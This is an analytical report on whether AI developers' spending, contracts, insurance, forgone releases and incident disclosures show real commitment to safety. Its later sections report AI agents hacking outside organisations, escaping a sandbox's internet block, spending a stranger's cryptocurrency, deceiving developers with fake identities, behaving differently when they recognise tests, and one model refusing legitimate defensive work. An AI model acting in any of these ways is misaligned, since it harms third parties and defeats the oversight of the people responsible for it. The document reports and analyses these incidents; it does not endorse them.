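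Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in Amazon's accounts that Amazon had lent Anthropic $8.0 billion through notes that convert into shares, and could invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. According to Forlini, the potential financing from Anthropic's infrastructure partners in 2026 includes $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

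These sums are too small to explain the contracts. Even if Amazon's notes, its option and its $15 billion of potential financing are all separate, they total $28 billion, about a quarter of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon. Still, an investment by a supplier is weaker evidence than the same investment by a pension fund, because the supplier gets some of its money back in sales.

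Supplier-investors might also press a developer to release models quickly, since they earn more when it uses more computing power. At Anthropic, they largely can't do this by voting, because its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). But Forlini notes that suppliers could prioritize their own AI products when computing power is short, which is a considerable threat to a company that rents nearly all of its computers.

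### How binding the contracts are

AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about two-thirds of the value it counted, as non-cancellable. Anthropic can cancel part of another $218 billion. It can still end its binding contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the computers, so construction delays would postpone payment.

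OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent document, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts. A $250 billion commitment would be much weaker evidence of OpenAI's expectations if the company could cancel it next year for a small fee. OpenAI's totals have also changed quickly. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The increase doesn't suggest that OpenAI is losing confidence, but it shows that the plans aren't fixed.

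In November, Oracle announced that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, and that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle said that some of the financing came from its own vendors. The announcement addresses Oracle's ability to build the data centres, but not OpenAI's ability to pay for them over the life of the contract.

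Suppliers might prefer to renegotiate with a struggling customer than to bankrupt it, so readers should discount the headline totals, perhaps heavily for the later years. But the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes within 12 months is more than it earns in a year at its present rate, and the contracts leave it little time to reconsider that spending.

### Why a data centre is weak evidence of care

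Suppose 60% of developers that expect rapid progress would sign contracts on this scale, compared with 10% of those that secretly expect a plateau (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 6, and a reader who starts out 50% confident that the developer is sincere about its forecasts should move to 86%. But careful and careless developers both need computers. If 60% of each would sign, the ratio is 1, and the contracts shouldn't change a reader's opinion of the developer's safety testing.

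Data centres do well on two of the four questions: outsiders can observe them, and the decision to build them is fairly hard to reverse. Google expects its servers to last six years and its buildings seven to 40. Data centres fail the other two questions because a chip costs a careless developer the same as a careful one and earns both the same revenue.

Developers sometimes answer that they also need large computers for safety work, because nobody can study the dangers of an advanced model without having one. This is true, and it could be a good reason for a careful company to stay in the race. But a careless developer would buy the same machines and could give the same explanation, so an outsider can't use either to tell the two apart.

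Long contracts can even make a developer less able to keep its safety promises. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so research made up about 80% of the total. If it stopped all research and training for six months in 2027, it would still owe about $35 billion in that time. With the same split, about $28 billion of that would be for research computers that sat idle unless it found another use for them.

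A brief halt would be much cheaper. Anthropic would owe roughly $2.7 billion for computing during the 14-day wait that Amodei has promised, but it would keep using nearly all of the computers it pays for, because the wait applies only to using a new model to improve later ones.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and suppliers could cut off its access to computers. An executive deciding whether to stop training would have to consider this risk as well as the model.

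A long halt might be somewhat cheaper for a careful developer than for a careless one, because the careful developer could use the idle computers to test its models and study how they work. It would still be very expensive for either. The cost also grows as a company signs more contracts, so a promise to pause that it made sincerely in 2023, when it had few of them, might be far harder to keep in 2028.

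Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations showed a need for more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mills notes that Anthropic also acknowledged its models might advance faster than it could develop safety measures for them.

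Anthropic tries to counter the commercial pressure with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its board. In principle, they could accept a loss that shareholders wouldn't. But Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

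### Spending on safety teams and research

Spending on safety tests is at least relevant to safety claims, but none of the leading developers appears to publish its total spending on safety. Anthropic disclosed its research computing bill to the nearest $100 million but doesn't seem to have said how much of it went to safety work. The closest OpenAI has come is its 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it then had to safety work, which it never accounted for in public.

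One disclosed sum gives a sense of scale. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Set against the $9.7 billion it spent on research computing in the same half-year, this is

$20 million ÷ $9,700 million ≈ 0.2%

The gift is political spending, and Anthropic surely spends far more on its safety teams. If those teams used 5% of its research computing, their share would cost $485 million over six months, about 24 times the gift. But the 5% is a guess, and an outsider could as easily guess 1% or 20%.

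A developer that published the percentage of its research computing spent on safety would still need to define what counts as safety. For example, a developer with $10 billion of research computing might spend $100 million on tests for dangerous abilities, $400 million on training models to refuse harmful requests and $1 billion on making them follow instructions more reliably. It could truthfully report that it spends 1%, 5% or 15% on safety, depending on which of these it includes. Customers want models that follow instructions, so even a developer with no interest in safety would spend the $1 billion.

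A careless developer would struggle to fake the $100 million, as long as somebody checked that the tests took place and that the results went to people who could stop a release.

Safety teams may need time from their employers more than money. A developer can give 5% of its computers to safety researchers and still release its next model on schedule, but a safety review that takes an extra month delays the whole company. Executives who are glad to fund the researchers may be much less willing to wait for the reviewers. A company can therefore have a large safety budget and never let safety slow it down, so readers learn more from a budget if they also know how often a review has changed a release date.

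Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic may be presenting itself as less cautious to investors than to the public. Either version could be more accurate, because Anthropic wants to look profitable to investors and careful to the public.

Grants to outside researchers are easier to observe. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute that pays for research on keeping AI under control. Such grants have real advantages, because the recipients don't work for OpenAI and can publish results it dislikes. But $7.5 million would employ only about 14 people for a year at the $550,000 that Anthropic reportedly offers mid-level staff, so even a careless developer would consider it a low price for good publicity.

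In October 2025, the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI announced a much larger initial commitment of $25 billion to two causes, health and what it called AI resilience. It didn't say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it, so the share for safety could be anything from a small fraction to most of it.

### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders also pay to influence the laws that will govern them. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund, opposes state laws that it thinks would hold the industry back. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy. Meta has financed its own political groups.

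A donation in support of a strict testing law separates careful AI developers from careless ones much less effectively than the law itself would. Suppose that complying with the law would cost a careful developer $20 million, since it already runs most of the tests, and a careless one $200 million (both figures are invented). If a $20 million donation raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, it adds an expected $0.2 million to the careful developer's costs and $2 million to the careless one's. Including the donation, the totals are almost the same, at $20.2 million and $22 million.

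The difference would be larger if the company's support were decisive, for example because legislators were waiting to hear whether the industry could accept the bill. A chief executive's testimony for one specific, binding rule might then be better evidence than $20 million for a campaign group, even though testifying costs almost nothing.

A large developer can also have selfish reasons to want regulation. Strict rules may burden it less than its smaller competitors. And a company known for caution attracts customers and recruits by campaigning for safety, whether or not the law passes.

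Spending against regulation is just as hard to interpret. Opponents of state laws commonly argue that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable and a single national standard would be better. A careful company could sincerely believe this, but it would be more credible if it also spent money promoting a national standard with real penalties.

### Promises to pay if a safety claim is false

A purchase commitment shows outsiders how much demand a company expects. A warranty, by contrast, obliges the seller to pay if a claim it made about the product is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular cause, such as a lawsuit.

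Suppose a developer promises to pay victims $1 billion if criminals use its model in a certain kind of cyberattack within a year. If the chance of this is 1% for a careful developer and 10% for a careless one (again, invented figures), the promise costs the careful developer $10 million on average and the careless one $100 million. If the trust it earns is worth $50 million to either, the careful developer gains $40 million by making the promise and the careless one loses $50 million, so only the careful one makes it. This satisfies Spence's condition much better than a data centre does, because carelessness makes the promise more expensive.

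The indemnities that developers offer mostly concern matters other than safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises are valuable to customers and would be expensive for a company that was reckless about copyright, but a developer could manage its copyright risk well and still test poorly for biological weapons risks. No leading developer seems to offer a general warranty that its models won't cause a catastrophe or that its safeguards will work as described.

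Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. Their value for safety depends on which losses they cover and who can claim. For example, Hugging Face wasn't a party to any contract for the tests that led OpenAI's models to attack it, so an indemnity for OpenAI's customers wouldn't have helped it.

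Developers may also try to pass the risk to their customers. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that AI agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims, and that it wasn't certain how far its contracts would protect it. Outsiders reading a developer's terms of service should look for clauses that limit its liability as well as for indemnities. A company that advertises its safeguards but disclaims responsibility when they fail could make the same claim about safeguards that don't work.

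Even a generous warranty is limited by what the company can pay. If a developer with $131 billion in cash, Anthropic's figure in October, ran a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $10 billion. The developer's expected payment would be only $1.3 billion if victims could collect nothing beyond that cash. It would have reason to prevent small accidents but too little reason to prevent the enormous ones that most of the safety claims are about. A company with large computing bills may also have spent its cash by the time of an accident. An escrow deposit of the kind Patell and Guest suggest for governments would at least ensure that the money was there.

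### What insurers will cover

An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it is too trusting, and it can insist on inspecting the safety tests before it agrees. Its price could therefore be very useful evidence of the developer's safety. In the warranty example, an insurer that could tell the two developers apart would charge the careful one about $10 million and the careless one about $100 million, plus its expenses.

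If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, having insurance may be a sign of carelessness. With equal numbers of each, the insurer would have to charge everyone about $55 million. That is more than the careful developers' risk justifies, so they might go without. The only buyers would then be careless, and the price would rise to $100 million. Insurance is therefore evidence of care only if the insurer inspected the developer first.

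Insurance also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays for the accident. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of any loss.

In 2026 many insurers seem to prefer avoiding AI risk to pricing it. In January Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for ordinary business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Some firms sell separate cover. Germany's Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised. This helps a bank whose fraud detector fails, but it is much narrower than cover for a catastrophe.

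Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its existing policy might not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover an ordinary legal risk, the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case.

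The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning "a signal", as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*. The warning is better evidence about the industry than about Anthropic. Insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has ever occurred, so they would hesitate to cover even the most careful developer. Their reluctance is some evidence that people with money at stake can't rule out very large losses, but it barely helps identify the safest developer.

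If one insurer inspected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and offered each the same $1 billion policy, the public would learn more about their relative safety from the three prices than from all their data centres. Each developer could publish what it pays for such cover, but none appears to do so.

### How the uses of money compare

The first three rows of this table are mainly evidence about expected profits. The other rows are relevant to safety, but they differ greatly in how much more a careless developer would have to pay than a careful one.

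| Use of money | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it cost a careless developer more? | Is it about safety? | Is it hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes, for companies that publish accounts | No | No | Fairly |
| Computing contracts | Anthropic's terms, but few of OpenAI's | No, and they make pausing expensive for both | No | Depends on the right to cancel |
| Outside investment | Usually the total and the valuation | No | No | Investors can often sell |
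| Safety staff and computing | Hardly at all | Only if someone checks how the company uses the results | Yes, if the definition is narrow | No, a company can cut the budget next year |
| Research grants | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes, once the company has paid |
| Support for strict laws | Partly | Slightly, or much more if the support is decisive | Yes, but it may also hurt rivals | A law is, a donation changes little |
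| Warranty or indemnity for safety failures | Yes, if the company publishes the terms | Yes, up to what the company can pay | Yes, if it covers harm to outsiders | Yes, until the contract ends |
| Insurance after an inspection | Only if the company publishes the price | Yes, through a higher price | Yes, for the harms it covers | Usually for the length of the policy |

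## Revenue and releases given up for stated safety reasons

A developer that delays a model or turns away a customer on safety grounds may give outsiders better evidence that it takes safety seriously than it could by spending the same amount. A data centre earns a developer the same revenue however careful the developer is, whereas a cancelled release earns nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed models or turned away customers on safety grounds more than once, and critics have accused both of gaining more from it than they lost.

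### Why turning down money can be better evidence than spending it

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a careful developer and a careless one $300 million each in sales, and would remove a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage (all figures are invented). On average, the testing prevents $200 million of damage. The careful developer counts all of that damage, so it sees a net cost of $100 million. The careless developer counts only the tenth it would have to pay for, so it sees a net cost of $280 million. If delaying would earn either developer $200 million worth of trust from outsiders, only the careful one would delay.

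The delay separates them because its main product is safety, which only the careful developer values in full.

However, the difference between them can easily disappear. In the table, each developer's gain is the value of trust plus the damage it counts, minus the sales it permanently loses.

| Situation (in $ million) | Sales lost for good | Value of trust | Careful developer's gain from delaying | Careless developer's gain from delaying | Who delays |
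|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 300 | 200 | 100 | −80 | Only the careful one |
| The model would have sold little anyway | 50 | 200 | 350 | 170 | Both |
| Two-thirds of the customers wait and buy later | 100 | 200 | 300 | 120 | Both |
| Caution also attracts recruits and investors | 300 | 400 | 300 | 120 | Both |

A developer also gives up nothing by delaying a model that wasn't ready, or that it didn't have enough computers to run for everybody. It can still say it waited for safety reasons, and few outsiders could contradict it.

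### The first Claude model

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. In a case study of how companies release language models, CSET praised Anthropic for waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

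Anthropic's motives for delaying Claude's release should be judged by what it expected to lose, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone knew how many people would want a chatbot. In hindsight the delay may have been enormously expensive, since ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world. But Anthropic was a small company and may have had too few computers and staff to serve millions of users, in which case it gave up much less than ChatGPT's later success suggests. Outsiders also had only Anthropic's word for when Claude was ready.

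The brief caused a quarrel at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's nonprofit board. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her in the autumn of 2023 that the brief criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised a competitor's. He had a reasonable point, since American regulators were investigating OpenAI and criticism from a director carries extra weight. Toner defended the brief as academic work, written for CSET to help policymakers judge other people's intentions. OpenAI's leaders discussed removing her, and that November she and three other directors dismissed Altman. The board's public explanation didn't mention the brief.

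If Altman thought a few pages by a think tank were worth fighting over, a reputation for caution was presumably valuable. The delay gave Anthropic some of that reputation, so it is weaker evidence than if nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's later conduct weakened it further. A critic whose case appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Claude 2 fitted that description because it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as one of the best models available.

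Anthropic's defenders answer that it never published such a promise, and that people based their expectations on private conversations and an offhand line in a blog post. They may well be right that nobody broke a commitment, but an outsider who used the 2022 delay to predict Anthropic's later behavior was wrong. The delay was evidence about the priorities of a small company with no product, and within two years Anthropic had to keep customers and beat a competitor.

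### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

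Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relies on a court opinion for the dates of the dispute that followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, but Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

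Anthropic challenged the department's two legal designations in separate courts. It won in California in August, when a federal judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. It lost in Washington on 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the other 2–1. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company disagreed and was considering seeking further review.

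The majority's reasoning partly supports the Pentagon's side. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Whatever one thinks of the two bans, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on software that might not carry out an order halfway through an operation.

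This is the best-documented sacrifice by any AI developer, because the Pentagon, Anthropic's opponent, confirms it and had no wish to make the company look principled. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract term, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, so the refusal itself seems to have caused the loss.

The size of the loss is harder to establish. $200 million is about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. But the company was smaller in February, and being shut out of contractors' Pentagon work could easily cost it more than losing the contract did. It may also have won back some of the money from customers who dislike surveillance, and it has probably found recruiting easier.

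By late September, Anthropic had been excluded for seven months and had suffered a defeat in court, apparently without accepting Hegseth's terms. It might have expected to lose little by refusing because it thought he would back down, but a company that was only posing would have had good reason to settle in March. A careless developer would have had less reason to refuse than Anthropic did, because it wouldn't mind if Claude helped with surveillance.

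The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep certain limits on how customers use its models, even when a powerful customer objects, but it is not good evidence of how well Anthropic tests the models.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, to selected partners in April 2026, giving up the revenue a general release would have brought in. It hasn't said how much that was. It still published a 244-page system card for the model, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*.

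The restriction didn't last long in its original form. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and an executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many customers who wanted Mythos in April could have bought it two or three months later, as in the third row of the table.

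A careful company would also hold a model back until it had better safeguards and then sell it. The self-interested explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April, or that a model nobody can buy attracts attention. Outsiders could distinguish the two explanations if they knew how much spare computing power Anthropic had that month and what it changed before June.

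Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that forty companies received the supposedly too-dangerous model and that it then leaked. The leak reduces the safety gained by giving up sales, and it suggests that Anthropic took more care in deciding who should have the model than in keeping it from everyone else. It doesn't make the original decision insincere, however.

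### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped or limited its own work several times between July and October 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026) give the company's account of the first few. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

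| What OpenAI held back | Why | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run of this kind | It wanted stronger security and more evidence that models would behave | Until 28 August |
| Parts of the work on its Astra model | It couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability | From 7 August, with the release following on 3 September |
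| Astra's most advanced hacking features | Criminals might misuse them | Only selected testers had them at launch |
| Training of its most advanced models | Experimental models had got around a block on internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did badly on safety tests | Cancelled |

"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for such a model, so it was keeping a written commitment when it slowed Astra, even though this was inconvenient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought it might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

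OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued during the pauses. A spokesperson said Astra was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", which outsiders can't check because they never knew the original release date.

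The most useful figure in OpenAI's account is its estimate that monitoring its models, which continues after the pauses end, takes about 20% as much computing power as running the activity it monitors. If OpenAI spends $1 billion on such activity (an invented figure), the monitoring costs another $200 million, and a careless competitor could use that computing power to serve customers. An auditor with access to the computing records could confirm the percentage fairly easily.

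The timing makes the pauses themselves weaker evidence. Constantin noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the three weeks before the company slowed Astra. Even a careless developer whose models have broken into another company has to find the security flaw, if only to avoid the lawsuits and regulatory action that a second attack would bring. If 95% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones would pause in that situation (these figures are again invented), the likelihood ratio is about 1.4.

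The September pause also followed a failure. OpenAI's experimental models had used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI tightened security, barred internet access and restarted training on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that it announced the restart only on 23 October, so a reader who had heard about the pause could have believed for three weeks that it was still going on.

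When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the advanced hacking features to a small group responsible for critical infrastructure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other paying customers would get the model "in the coming days". Very few people need a model that can break into a hardened browser, so OpenAI lost little by limiting that feature. It probably lost more by making Astra warier with everyone else. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the previous model refused 59%. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work.

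Such refusals do lose customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack by OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's refused to help, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic lost that work because its model was too cautious, and nobody was safer for it. Giving up revenue therefore doesn't always improve safety, even when the developer is sincere.

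An earlier delay at OpenAI cost it less. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model for people to download and run themselves, saying it needed more safety testing. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* (2025) called the delay indefinite, but OpenAI released the model less than a month later. OpenAI had a good reason to wait, since a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the model was free, so OpenAI lost almost no sales by waiting.

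### Whether safety warnings are advertising

Critics have long suspected AI companies of warning about their products in order to sell them. OpenAI faced that suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months before releasing it. Uljan Sharka goes further and charges that the alarm props up valuations, and OpenAI's Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI gave Astra a phased release, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared to Anthropic's. Altman may have changed his mind about such releases, or he may have objected only to how Anthropic presented its own.

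The charge is plausible because security companies can take a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as evidence that it would be useful to them. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, it was both warning the public and describing a product to those customers.

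The blog Tech Trenches lists some suggestive dates for Anthropic. A promise that bound the company when it was worth $183 billion was no longer in force by the time it was worth $380 billion, and a call for the industry to slow down came three days after a call to go public. Tech Trenches does not conclude that the warnings are marketing, because dates can't establish intent. A company that sincerely feared its own technology and also wanted to sell shares could have done the same things on the same dates.

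A safety warning can also advertise the product, as "our model is too powerful to release" does. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI gave an unflattering reason for cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

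OpenAI made this announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where it would have liked to show a new model. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a stunt to excite investors, but saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and thought OpenAI would have known this. If Jackson was right, the warning was bad advertising to both users and investors, the audiences critics say it was meant for.

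The cancellation is therefore better evidence of care than the restricted release of Mythos, although OpenAI may recover much of the loss by building later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, as it said it would. OpenAI was also the only judge of how badly the model had done. If it had found GPT-6.1 disappointing for ordinary commercial reasons, it could have blamed the safety tests, though that would have been an odd choice because it also frightens customers away from its other models.

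The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute published test results that are harder for OpenAI to answer. It reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it never attacked the surrounding systems in a test where its predecessor tried to do so 56% of the time. Both results could be accurate, because the tests differed and Astra often seemed to know that the institute's were simulations. Withdrawing a model that customers were already paying for would have cost OpenAI more than cancelling one they had never used, so it would have been stronger evidence.

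Dismissing every warning as marketing also makes true warnings less useful, because a developer gains less from disclosing a real danger if it expects not to be believed. Similarly, laboratories in the early-warning model ignore rivals they suspect of exaggerating. A reader who can't determine a developer's motive can still check the specific claim. For example, the people who maintain widely used software would know whether Mythos found serious flaws in it.

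### Google, Meta and xAI

Google gave up military work years before Anthropic did. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, it decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was small at first, though Google's executives had reportedly hoped it would grow much larger. Google could also have lost staff by continuing, so the decision was partly a way to keep its engineers. It removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

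Meta, which has released many of its models for anyone to download, withheld a speech generator called Voicebox in June 2023 because people might misuse it to imitate voices. Meta had no existing Voicebox revenue to lose, and it got credit for the research by publishing a description of how the model worked. The decision was probably sensible, but a careless company would have given up only slightly more by doing the same.

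In January 2026 xAI restricted the image features of its Grok chatbot after users had made sexualised pictures of real people. Regulators in several countries were already making inquiries, and one of the first restrictions was to reserve image generation for paying subscribers on Musk's social network X. This limit is very weak evidence that xAI cares about safety, because the company imposed it under pressure and it may even sell subscriptions.

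Jackson argues that Google, Meta and xAI have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns because they are behind and want to catch up. That is a reason to watch them closely, but it doesn't show that they have released anything they should have held back. These three may have given up more than outsiders know, because a developer that quietly abandons a dangerous model leaves no public record of it. To get credit, they would have to let someone outside the company see the cancelled model's test results and planned release date.

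## Statements with legal penalties, and inspection by outsiders

A developer that reports its own failures before anyone else finds them gives outsiders some reason to believe its other statements. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were training or testing them. These incidents offer an unusual chance to see how often developers report their failures first, because victims, journalists and a prime minister also learned of some of them. Readers can compare when each incident happened with when the developer admitted it.

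### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, gives most of the dates in this table.

| Incident | When it happened | Who revealed it first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | About 10–13 July | Hugging Face, which suspected an AI agent; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | 8 to 11 days until OpenAI's statement |
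| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | By August | Reuters, around the start of September | OpenAI kept quiet for weeks |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | 98 days |
| Anthropic's models hacked three organisations | Before 30 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | Unclear, because Anthropic found them by searching old test records |
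| A Meta model hacked another company | Before 5 August | Meta, on 5 August | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May | Google, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it | About four months |

Anthropic does fairly well in this comparison. It searched more than 141,000 test runs, which a careless developer could have chosen not to do, and announced what it found nine days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. But it also had a selfish reason to go first, because journalists were by then asking every developer about such incidents, and the three organisations might have noticed the intrusions themselves.

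One company's disclosure can also help other companies. The outside firm Irregular ran the tests in which the Meta and Google models escaped. It said Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Outsiders reported all three of the OpenAI cases before OpenAI did. OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident when Reuters reported it (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). But newspapers give the most space to incidents that a company didn't announce, so the table probably makes OpenAI's record look worse than it was. OpenAI set up a public page for such cases after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases,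 most of them from May or June.

OpenAI mostly explains the delays by saying it didn't know about the incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four cases the company added that week all happened in June, and that it didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this in September. Altman said the company was conducting an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet.

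If that is right, OpenAI wasn't hiding those cases, but anything it said in July about how its agents behaved relied on records that nobody had searched properly.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the German case for weeks, so ignorance doesn't explain that case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company also took too long to reveal the Medicare incident. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", which doesn't address the delay.

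OpenAI has become faster since then. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, so the company found and published it within ten days. It also says it now monitors all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning.

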